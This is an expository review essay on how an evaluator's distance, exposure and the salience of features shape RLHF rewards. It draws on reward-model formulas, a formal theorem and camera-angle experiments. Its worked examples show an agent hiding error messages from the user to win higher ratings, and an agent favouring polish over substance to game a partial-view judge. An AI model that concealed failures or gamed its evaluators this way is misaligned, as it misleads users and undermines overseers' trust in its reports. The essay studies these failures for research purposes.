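# How an evaluator's vantage point shapes which behaviours get rewarded

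## How a human judgment becomes a reward, and what the judge can see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce what people's ratings or choices favour. Chatbot developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. These evaluators, or judges, see only some of what the system did, for a limited time and from a particular position. The same is true of a shopper who reviews a phone or a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot. These conditions may affect people's judgments and, in turn, the behaviour of a system trained on those judgments.

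For example, a rater might compare two chatbot answers to a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. Answer A, in four plain sentences, tells the tenant to find the date by which the landlord had to return the money, write a letter that cites it, and keep a copy. Answer B is three times as long, with headings, a confident tone and links to two official-looking pages, but it gives the wrong deadline. The rater reads both, chooses B, and never learns whether the tenant got the money back.

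The case is invented, but the working conditions are ordinary. Judging a chatbot response took just under a minute on average in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), and choosing between two long answers to deliberately hard questions took about seven minutes in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Judges can work at that pace without checking an answer's claims. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers judging an early Anthropic chatbot were told to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but were not expected to check many facts. They often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work.

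### From a click to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe in three stages. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in any question and answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage changes the policy, the rule by which the system chooses what to do.

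The reward model saves labour, because reinforcement learning needs far more scored examples than people could supply. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on contractors' choices between pairs of video clips. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to answer. The training needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. So the rater's few minutes with the deposit question affect the scores of answers that no person will read.

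Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the plain answer A scores 1 and the polished answer B scores 2. A's score minus B's is −1, so the formula gives A a 27% chance of winning and B a 73% chance. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 3 gives the leader about 95%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

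Training uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the rater chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for B and 1.31 for a vote for A, so repeated votes for A would narrow the gap between the two scores and eventually raise A's above B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

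The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A high score therefore means that an answer usually beats the alternatives, which it can do without being right. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the other one, and in some pairs both are wrong.

The formula also treats each choice as a noisy reading of one underlying strength, and real choices are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors supplied the data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the three-stage recipe, and that those who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and the raters chose independently, each rater would have picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, which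 corresponds to a score gap of roughly 1.6. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

Collecting more data averages out raters' random errors, but not the blind spots they share. If every rater sees B's headings and none sees the tenant's bank balance, adding a thousand raters will only make the score for headings more precise. The formula has no term for what the raters could see or for what happened afterwards.

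RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and AI models now do much of the comparing that people used to do. Yet Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some methods adjust the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't help with the deposit question because they still train on the same click on B.

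### Distance, exposure and salience

An evaluator's vantage point is the set of conditions under which they encounter the behaviour. It has three components, which are easy to confuse.

Distance is how far the evaluator stands from the behaviour, in space or in role. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) varies distance in space using virtual reality. A robot drives past a group of pedestrians, and the viewer watches the same path from overhead, through the eyes of the pedestrian nearest the robot (just under a metre away) or through the eyes of the one farthest from it (about two and a half metres). Distance in role runs from the person the behaviour affects, through the user and the onlooker, to someone who reads a transcript later. The tenant is close in this sense and the paid rater is far away. Lambert lists as unsettled whether the person who wrote a question should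 also judge the answers. The worry is that an evaluator this close may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

Exposure is how much the evaluator gets to see, and it has two parts. Coverage is the share of the behaviour and its consequences that the evaluator observes. Contact time is how long, or how often, the evaluator has dealt with the agent. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about what training favours when judges see only part of the behaviour, and gives an example of low coverage. An assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant sends the error message to a place where the user will never see it. The log looks clean, so a trusting user rewards the assistant.

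Salience is how strongly a feature draws attention, regardless of how important it is. A conspicuous feature is one that people notice at once, such as length, polish, a gesture or a confident tone.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. The overhead viewer is far from the robot but sees its whole path, while the nearest pedestrian is within arm's reach of it but sees only part of what it does to everyone else. Someone who has used the installation assistant every day for a year, but reads only its closing message, has long contact time and poor coverage. An auditor who spends one afternoon with the complete logs has little contact time but good coverage. Removing the headings from answer B changes only salience, since the rater, the advice and the time available stay the same. A robot that nods to a pedestrian without altering its path is a similar case, at least if the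 nod is only decorative.

Paid raters tend to be distant in role, see none of the consequences and leave after a few minutes, whereas users may stay with a chatbot for months. The mismatch in contact time matters because short-term preferences can overstate long-term approval, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Because raters and users differ in role, coverage and contact time at once, a comparison between them isn't enough to establish which of the three produced a difference in their judgments.

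### Three links that could each fail

The suspicion that brief, distant judges reward show over usefulness is a chain of three claims:

1. The weighting link: judges with little exposure give more weight to conspicuous features than judges with more exposure do.
2. The gap link: those features come apart from substance, meaning what the behaviour achieves for the people it serves.
3. The training link: selection or training on such judgments then produces more show and less substance.

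The lens model, an old framework from psychology, helps to keep weighting and gap separate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes it as a model in which a judge cannot observe an object's qualities directly and infers them from cues. How heavily the judge relies on a cue is separate from how well the cue tracks the quality. A rater who relies heavily on length does no harm if longer answers really are more useful.

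In the deposit question, suppose A is one unit better in substance, B is two units better in polish, and the rater weights every unit equally. B then leads by one point and wins 73% of the time, as before. If greater exposure cuts the weight on polish to a fifth, B's advantage in polish is worth only 0.4 points. A then leads by 0.6 and wins about 65% of the time, so the training signal now favours A even though neither answer has changed.

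An experiment would provide good evidence for the weighting link if it showed people the same behaviour, randomly varied how much of it they saw or how long they experienced it, and found that the conspicuous feature influenced their judgments less as exposure grew. A simple fall in ratings over time is much weaker evidence, because it may be a novelty effect (a change that newness causes and that fades with contact) and may occur for plain and showy versions alike. Long studies also lose participants, and if the disappointed leave first, the remaining ratings will be too high. If polish influences experienced judges as much as newcomers, the link fails, because people would have a bias toward polish that lack of exposure doesn't cause.

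Testing the gap link requires a measure of substance that does not come from the same rating, such as whether the deposit came back, whether the code ran, or how many factual errors the answer contained. Asking the rater how useful the answer seemed would not work because of the halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality influences judgments of the others. A weak or negative relation between the conspicuous feature and the independent measure would support the link, and a clear positive relation would count against it. It is also hard to say where show ends and substance begins. Headings may help an anxious tenant find the one step that matters. If part of the robot's job is to avoid making people nervous, a nod that makes a pedestrian less nervous is partly substance.

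The first two links could hold without the training link, because the biased weight might be small beside the weight on substance, or other stages of training might correct for it. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of one model, one on judgments made with little exposure and the other on judgments made with more, and then measure both on outcomes that no rater scored. If the copy trained on brief judgments produced more show and worse outcomes, that would support the link as stated. More show with unchanged outcomes would support only half of it, and better outcomes would count against it. Conversely, a feature that tracks substance well in ordinary answers may stop doing so once training rewards it, because a model can add headings without adding anything for them to organise.

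### When two different ratings are both right

Judges with different vantage points can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a robot passes close to one pedestrian to leave five others plenty of room. The pedestrian says the robot was unpleasant, while an onlooker on a balcony says it handled the crowd well. The pedestrian is reporting what it was like to be passed, and the onlooker is reporting how the whole group fared.

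Researchers in child mental health have argued over this problem for decades, because parents and teachers often describe the same child differently. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, set out two rival explanations. One is bias, as when a parent in low spirits notices and remembers more bad behaviour. The other is that the child behaves differently at home and at school, and each adult accurately reports on the setting they know. Averaging the two reports makes sense if the difference is noise, but if the child is calm at home and disruptive at school, the average is inaccurate for both settings.

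More agreement between judges would not show that they are right, because two people can agree by looking at the same surface features. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Whose School Is Safe?*, propose a better test for a setting in which children, teachers and principals all report on the same school. They treat validity as depending on both the informant and the outcome, so each person's report should best predict the outcomes that person observes. If children's reports kept the same advantage over adults' reports for outcomes further from children's own experience, that would be evidence against the idea that each informant is an expert on a particular setting.

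In the tenant's case, the rater may be very good at judging whether an answer is clear or rude but poor at judging whether the advice works. The click on B is an error if it was supposed to record which answer would recover the deposit, but not if it was supposed to record which one reads better. Some clicks may record neither. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues on the screen. The standard reward model treats all these clicks the same way and returns one number.

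## Formal models of a judge who sees only part of the behaviour

Lang and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model of how a judge chooses, except that the judge sees only part of what the agent did and has to guess the rest. They otherwise assume favourable conditions, in which a single judge with fixed values knows what every outcome would be worth and compares as many pairs as the developers want. Any remaining failures come from what the judge doesn't see and how the judge guesses about it.

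### From what happened to what the judge believes

In the model, a run of the agent is a sequence of states, $\vec{s}$, also called a trajectory. One such run might be "driver installed, second program failed, stopped". Each state carries a reward, and the return $G(\vec{s})$ adds up the rewards along the run. The judge cares about the return but sees only a sequence of observations, $\vec{o}$, such as the lines of a log file. Different runs can leave the same log, so the judge holds a belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$, the probability that the run was $\vec{s}$ given the log $\vec{o}$. The judge then values a run at the average return of all the runs that might have produced its log:

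$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}\,')$$

Choices between two logs follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these believed returns in place of the scores.

The training program fits a return to the choices as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if each run always produces the same log, it recovers the believed return $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the true return $G$, up to a constant that makes no difference. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model built on the judge's beliefs about features of the behaviour. Developers want a policy $\pi$ with a high average true return $J(\pi)$, but standard training raises its average believed return $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem.

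### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge can be wrong about a run in two directions, and Lang and colleagues keep them apart. The overestimation error of a run is $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and its underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. A bar over either symbol marks its average over the runs that a policy produces. The definitions compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

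- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The judge overestimates the policy more, and the policy looks better.
- **Overjustification:** $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The judge underestimates the policy less, but the policy achieves less.

Neither definition requires intent, so an agent that has merely learned which command earns good ratings can meet the definition of deceptive inflation. Overjustification is less intuitive, because informing the judge is normally good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next week.

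Their main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations, meaning that each state always produces the same observation. Take a policy $\pi^*$ that is best by true return but not by believed return, and a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ that is best by believed return but not by true return. Then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

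The proof is short. For every run, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over runs gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for it than for $\pi^*$. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

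The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, which makes it hard to dispute but also limits what we can conclude from it. It describes the form a failure must take when the policy that looks best to the judge is not the best policy. How often the two differ, and by how much, depends on the task and on the judge's beliefs.

### Why hiding an error can pay

In the installation example from the previous section, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The driver alone is worth 1. The total rises to 11 if CUDA installs successfully and falls to −4 if the installation fails with an error message in the log. If the agent hides the error message, the total for a failed installation is −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones.

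A log that shows only the driver could therefore mean either that the agent stopped there or that it failed and hid the failure. If the judge thinks these equally likely, it values this log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. That is better than the −4 for a visible failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options compare as follows.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | Average return as the judge believes it |
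|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this judge's choices selects for hidden errors. The policy appears to improve by 1 but actually gets worse by 0.5. The judge's average overestimate therefore rises from 0 to 1.5, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

The result holds even though the judge already assigns a probability of one-half to a cover-up. Hiding a failure stops helping only when that probability passes five-sixths, the point at which the judge rates a silent log as low as a visible failure. A larger penalty for hidden failures lowers this threshold. If the penalty is 5 instead of 1, a probability of one-half is enough to remove the advantage of hiding.

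A more suspicious judge, however, creates a problem of its own, called overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent does best to stop after the driver, and that the judge believes with 90% probability that a silent log is a cover-up. Stopping is worth 1, but the judge values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. Training therefore selects an installation that fails nine times in ten, because a visible failure at least shows that the agent hid nothing.

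In a companion example, the agent's task is to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only failures, so a successful installation is silent. The user would like a quiet installation, but standard training does not produce one, however trusting the judge is. The agent skips NumPy altogether if the judge gives credit for silence, and otherwise fills the log with detail the user does not want.

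According to Lang and colleagues, the gap disappears in one case, when the judge knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly from it. A judge who knew that the agent always hid its errors would read every silent log as a failure and value it at −5, so hiding errors would earn the agent nothing. They call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that someone who has worked with an agent for months could come to know what its silent logs usually mean without seeing a fuller log. That knowledge would go out of date when training changed the agent.

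### When feedback still fixes the return

If part of the trouble is that the training program ignores the judge's blind spots, developers could try to model them. Suppose the program knows exactly what the judge believes on seeing each log. Theorem 5.2 states what it can then learn. The choices fix the true return, up to a constant, if and only if no other change to the return would leave all of the judge's valuations as they were. In symbols, the condition is

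$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

Here $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes that average to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible log. The set $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains the changes that can result from giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the judge's choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the judge thinks them equally likely, raising the value of one by 100 and lowering the other by 100 changes no choice. A program that infers values from those choices could therefore assign a very high value to success with error messages switched off, and train the agent to switch them off, even with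 a perfect model of the judge.

The NumPy example also contains two runs with the same log, but it has no ambiguity. The states in the run that stops after Python also appear in other runs whose logs have only one explanation, so the value of stopping there can be worked out from those runs. The value of the quiet installation then follows from the judge's valuation of the silent log. Partial coverage can thus leave enough information to determine these values, provided that what is hidden in one run is visible in another.

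Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four versions of the two examples, with a simulated judge. Standard training missed the best policy in all four. Training that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, but the proof applies only when there is no ambiguity. With real judges, the harder task would be to find out what they believe about the parts they cannot see, and those beliefs may differ from person to person.

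### Polish and substance

These examples depend on what is missing from a log. The suspicion about judges who look briefly and from a distance also concerns what they do see, because polish is quicker to notice than substance. An illustration made for this text, with invented numbers, combines the two concerns.

An agent has one unit of effort to divide between polish, $v$, and substance, $s$. Each equals the square root of the effort put into it, so each further bit of effort adds less. True value is $s + 0.2v$, so a unit of polish is worth a fifth as much as a unit of substance. The judge sees all of the polish and a share $p$ of the substance, and gives the score $v + ps$.

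Suppose an agent divides its effort between polish, $v$, and substance, $s$, with $v^2$ and $s^2$ as the shares of effort, so that $v^2 + s^2 = 1$. An agent that maximises $av + bs$ will produce polish and substance in the ratio $a$ to $b$. If true value is $0.2v + s$, an agent that maximises it puts about 4% of its effort into polish. If the judge sees all of the polish but only 30% of the substance, and so gives a score of $v + 0.3s$, an agent that maximises the score puts about 92% of its effort into polish. Switching from maximising true value to maximising the score raises the score from about 0.49 to 1.04 and lowers true value from about 1.02 to 0.48.

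Adding a fixed amount to each score for the unseen 70% does not change the agent's incentive. If the judge adds 0.7, say, the well-made answer scores 1.19 and the polished one 1.74. The difference is still 0.55, so the judge still prefers the polished answer 63.5% of the time. An allowance helps only if it varies with what the agent did.

One such allowance would be to treat the visible 30% as a sample and scale it up. That gives the score $v + s$, the same as full coverage, as long as the agent cannot save its substance for the part the judge will look at. Even so, the agent does not return to the best split:

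| Score the agent maximises | Effort on polish | True value |
|---|---|---|
| $s + 0.2v$ (true value) | 4% | 1.02 |
| $v + 0.3s$ (30% coverage) | 92% | 0.48 |
| $v + s$ (full coverage) | 50% | 0.85 |
| $0.2v + 0.3s$ (30% coverage, polish at its true weight) | 31% | 0.94 |

The original score has two faults, low coverage and a weight on polish five times too high. With these numbers, correcting the weight helps more than correcting the coverage, though other numbers could reverse that. The table shows that more exposure might help a judge either by revealing more of the substance or by making polish count for less, so researchers who find better judgments after longer exposure would still have to determine which of these happened.

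If people who lay out an answer neatly also tend to check their facts, a judge choosing among finished answers is right to treat polish as evidence about the substance they cannot see. Suppose the judge assumes that the unseen substance matches the polish, so the score becomes $1.7v + 0.3s$. An agent that trains on this score puts 97% of its effort into polish, and true value falls to 0.37, lower than when the judge inferred nothing, because polish stops predicting substance once training rewards polish.

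Less value is lost if polish helps to produce substance, as when writing clear headings exposes a missing step. If each unit of polish adds half a unit of substance, maximising the original score, $v + 0.3s$, yields a true value of 0.93 out of a possible 1.22. This is a loss of 24%, compared with 53% in the basic example.

Economists worked out this distinction for employees long before chatbots. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, and critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. If the measurement of basic skills contains no random error, the best bonus rate for them is

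$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task adds to the difficulty of the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly teaching higher-order thinking becomes tiring as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, $C_{12}$ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than the benefit of basic skills alone would justify, and may even be negative. If teaching one makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger. Similarly, rewarding polish is safer when the work that goes into it also improves the substance.

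In an extreme case, the best contract pays no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into it, so a fixed fee is better. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without attention to detail, and that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner wishes.

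Whether the result carries over to a trained model depends partly on whether the model has anything like that willingness. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent it with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation, rather than goals the model has already absorbed, drives behaviour. They prove that whenever $\lambda$ is above zero and the evaluation leaves out some quality that matters, the agent falls short of the best allocation of its effort. A lower $\lambda$ can make the shortfall smaller. If $\lambda$ is one-half in the polish example, so that the agent maximises the average of the judge's score and true value, true value is 0.87 instead of 0.48.

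Wang and Huang also argue that coverage must shrink as agents gain tools. Each tool can go wrong alone or when paired with another, so ten tools give up to 55 things to check and twenty give up to 210. If evaluation effort grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the share checked falls towards zero. This assumes that each pair needs its own check. A test of the final result, such as whether the installed program runs, responds to many combinations at once, so a judgment may track the agent's steps better than the share of steps inspected suggests.

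### When comparing two speakers helps

In a more hopeful model, the judge knows something about the subject. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a judge who chooses between an expert, who knows the right answer, and a "quack", who knows nothing about it. Both speakers want only to be chosen, and the judge wants to choose the expert. The main application is a rater comparing two chatbots, one of which has the document or tool that the question requires.

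The right answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge has an estimate that may be off by up to $\bar{\varepsilon}$ in either direction, so the judge can rule out any answer further than $\bar{\varepsilon}$ from it. In the tenant's case, a rater who knows that landlords usually have a few weeks to return a deposit can reject "two years" but cannot decide between 21 days and 30. If only one answer is plausible, the judge knows which speaker is the expert, but if both are, the judge has no reason to favour either speaker.

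The outcome depends on how the judge breaks those ties. When $\bar{\varepsilon} = 0.5$, an answer of 0 is plausible to the judge half the time, and an answer of 1 only a quarter of the time. If the judge splits ties evenly, a quack who says 0 wins 25% of the time and one who says 1 wins 12.5%, so a quack does better by staying near the middle, where the judge is more likely to accept the answer. If the judge instead leans by the right amount towards the answer that was less expected beforehand, every answer gives the quack the same 21% chance of winning. The expert then does best by telling the truth, and the judge picks the expert 79% of the time. No other reward rule or form of debate between the speakers would do better.

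The arrangement still works when neither speaker is perfectly informed, provided that the less informed one knows only a noisier version of what the other knows. The proof does not cover speakers with independent sources, and two chatbots that have searched different websites may be closer to that case.

Even where the expert stays truthful, the comparison can reward an uninformed speaker for agreeing with the judge. This happens when right answers cluster strongly around the expected value, or when the judge's knowledge makes some answers gradually less likely instead of ruling them out. Reputation has a similar effect. If the judge initially thinks one speaker is twice as likely as the other to be the expert, and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is again 0.5, the favoured speaker stays within the middle half of the range when uninformed, while an uninformed rival uses the full range.

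Comparison alone does not prevent hidden errors, since they also occur in Lang and colleagues' model, where the judge compares two runs at a time. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the judge has independent knowledge that can expose a false answer, and breaks ties in a particular way. The Bradley–Terry formula instead splits ties evenly, which favours safe answers. Speakers in Hörner and Onuchic's model also cannot spend effort on making a wrong answer look more plausible. The model has many equilibria, including one in which both speakers give uninformative answers and the judge picks at random. The theorem identifies the best equilibrium for the judge but does not show that training would reach it.

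### What the models cannot show about real judges

None of these models tests whether judges with little exposure give more weight to conspicuous features. The polish example assumes that they do. Lang and colleagues' model leaves out salience, because its judge reads the whole log evenly and errs only about what lies behind it. The model therefore doesn't cover the mistake of a person who skims the log and stops at a reassuring green tick.

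The judges in the models are also better at probability than people are. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't compute an average return over every possible history. They call their assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. This is supported by one of their examples, in which two outcomes look identical and no pattern of choices, rational or not, would lead standard training to the best policy. But people might do better than the model in other ways. They can ask what happened, open the folder to see whether the program is there, or learn to distrust a log that is always clean.

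The direction of the error is also not fixed by the missing information alone. The same gap led to hidden failures with one judge and wasteful proof of honesty with another, when only the judges' beliefs and the odds of success differed. Predicting which will occur requires measuring what people assume about the parts they do not see. Lang and colleagues could not measure this in their own tests, because they used a simulated judge and set its beliefs themselves. They do cite experiments in which training on the judgments of hurried human evaluators produced misleading answers.

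Finally, the models assume that everything of value happens within the run the judge is rating. *RLHS* (2025) criticises Lang and colleagues for considering a user's interests only until the interaction ends. A judge with the complete log of the deposit conversation would have full coverage in their sense but still wouldn't know whether the landlord paid. The judge could learn that only from hindsight feedback.

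## Experiments that show the same behaviour from different viewpoints

An experimenter can test how a judge's position affects a rating by filming one event with two cameras, showing each film to different people and comparing their answers. Since the event is the same in both films, any consistent difference must come from the view or from something that changes along with it. Psychologists began running experiments like this in the 1970s to study how people judge one another, and roboticists now use the same method.

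### Facing the speaker

In *Point of View and Perceptions of Causality* (1975), the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske seated observers around two people having a conversation. Everyone heard the same words, but observers who faced one of the speakers gave that speaker more credit for steering the conversation, while those who could see both equally well divided the credit about evenly.

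Taylor and Fiske thought people often pick the most salient plausible cause instead of weighing several. If this is a lazy habit, careful thought should weaken it. Smith and Miller (1979), in *Salience and the Cognitive Mediation of Attribution*, tested this with 84 students, varying word order instead of seating. The students read sentences such as "Phil complains about his co-worker's habits" and judged how much Phil, or the habits, caused the situation. Half the sentences named the person first and half named the object first. Each came with further facts, such as whether Phil complains about everybody.

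Word order moved the average judgment by 0.7 points on a scale about 20 points wide, while the further facts moved it by 6.8. Word order influenced students who had to write down several explanations before answering as much as it influenced those who only ticked two boxes. Word order is a mild kind of salience, so the ten-to-one ratio may not hold for a face that fills a screen. Still, the experiment gives two reasons to be cautious about the suspicion that hurried judges reward showy behaviour: salience had little influence when people also had relevant facts, and putting more effort into the answer did not remove that influence.

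### Camera angles in filmed confessions

Police interrogations suit this method because whoever films one has to decide whether to point the camera at the suspect, the detective or both. In *Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter and Irvine (1986) staged an interrogation in which a detective accuses a woman of shoplifting and she eventually confesses. They showed it to 24 students, eight for each camera angle. Students who saw mainly the suspect thought the detective had used little coercion, those who saw both people equally thought he had used a moderate amount, and those who saw mainly the detective thought he had used a great deal.

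Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2002), in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, tested the idea under conditions closer to a real trial. They reconstructed the case of Bradley Page, a college student whom a jury had convicted of killing his girlfriend, largely because he had confessed. The reconstruction lasted about three hours, with a judge, lawyers and witnesses, and included a 30-minute confession that two cameras had filmed at the same time. The 205 mock jurors were students and older adults.

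When the camera faced Page, 31% of the jurors voted guilty, compared with 15% when it showed him and the detective in profile. Almost the same shares, 31% and 16%, thought he had confessed voluntarily. The judge explicitly warned some jurors not to let the camera angle influence them, but the judge's instructions made no significant difference to the verdicts. In a second experiment, 42 adults discussed the case in groups before voting. Pointing the camera at the detective cut the conviction rate by 35 percentage points compared with the profile view.

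Warnings may help so little because the camera angle affects what people take in as they watch, so they start reasoning from a slanted impression. Four experiments in *Illusory causation* (2002) support this explanation. It also fits the results of *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (2001), in which Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their judgments to a trial judge. These participants studied the confession more carefully, but the effect of the angle persisted. Overall, 75% of the people who saw mainly the suspect judged the confession voluntary, compared with 42% of those who saw both men equally.

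The camera angle changes both salience and coverage, however. Turning the camera towards the detective makes him more salient, but it also shows his expressions and hides the suspect's. A juror who notices more pressure from the detective may simply have had a better view of it.

In 2002, police in the United States usually pointed the camera at the suspect, the angle that produced the most convictions in these experiments. New Zealand's police adopted the profile view nationwide after reading Lassiter and Irvine's paper.

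### Body cameras and dashboard cameras

Police video can also show the same action from inside and outside. A body camera on an officer's chest films what is in front of the officer but little of the officer, while a dashboard camera often shows the officer's whole body. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments on the difference, all using clips with the sound removed.

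The best-controlled clips last six seconds and show one actor bumping into another, filmed simultaneously by a body camera and an outside camera. Viewers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the actor had done it intentionally. With male actors, the average was 2.66 for the body camera and 3.25 for the outside camera, and with female actors it was 2.79 and 3.58. Clips of real police incidents produced a similar gap, 5.10 against 5.61, and viewers of the body-camera versions also assigned the officer less blame and recommended less punishment. Across all eight experiments, the correlation between camera and judged intent was 0.30, a moderate effect. Jones, Crozier and Strange later reported a consistent result in *Look there!*.

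Turner and colleagues found no support for the idea that viewers of body-camera footage take the wearer's side because they see events from the wearer's position. Asking people to imagine themselves in the officer's place did not change their judgments of intent, and neither did telling them that the officer had injured or shot an innocent person.

Another explanation is that people attribute less intent to someone they can barely see. Turner and colleagues filmed actors deliberately tipping over a cup, dropping a magazine, kicking over a bin and pulling down a stuffed toy. The average rating of intent was 4.97 when the actor's body camera showed nothing of the actor. It was 6.46 when the camera showed the actor's arms or feet, about the same as the 6.40 when an outside camera showed the whole person.

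Turner and colleagues attribute this to salience, but coverage could also explain it. If the actor's body is out of shot, the viewer sees a cup fall over and has to infer that a hand pushed it. A further experiment points towards coverage. It added the actor's name and photograph to the clips without limbs, which should have drawn attention back to the actor, but the rating barely changed, from 5.42 to 5.48. Turner and colleagues suspect that moving arms matter more than a face because the arms show how the act unfolded.

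In the last experiment, 203 jury-eligible adults in Chicago decided whether to charge an officer. Everyone read the police report, and two of the three groups then watched footage of the incident.

| What participants had | Judged intent (1–7) | Would charge the officer with assault |
|---|---|---|
| report only | 2.10 | 73% |
| report and body-camera footage | 3.09 | 49% |
| report and dashboard-camera footage | 3.63 | 71% |

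In a study by Turner and colleagues, people who read a report and watched body-camera footage saw more intent in the officer's act than people who only read the report, yet fewer of them wanted to charge the officer. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it. Greater exposure to an event can therefore push two judgments of it in opposite directions, so it matters which question a developer asks evaluators.

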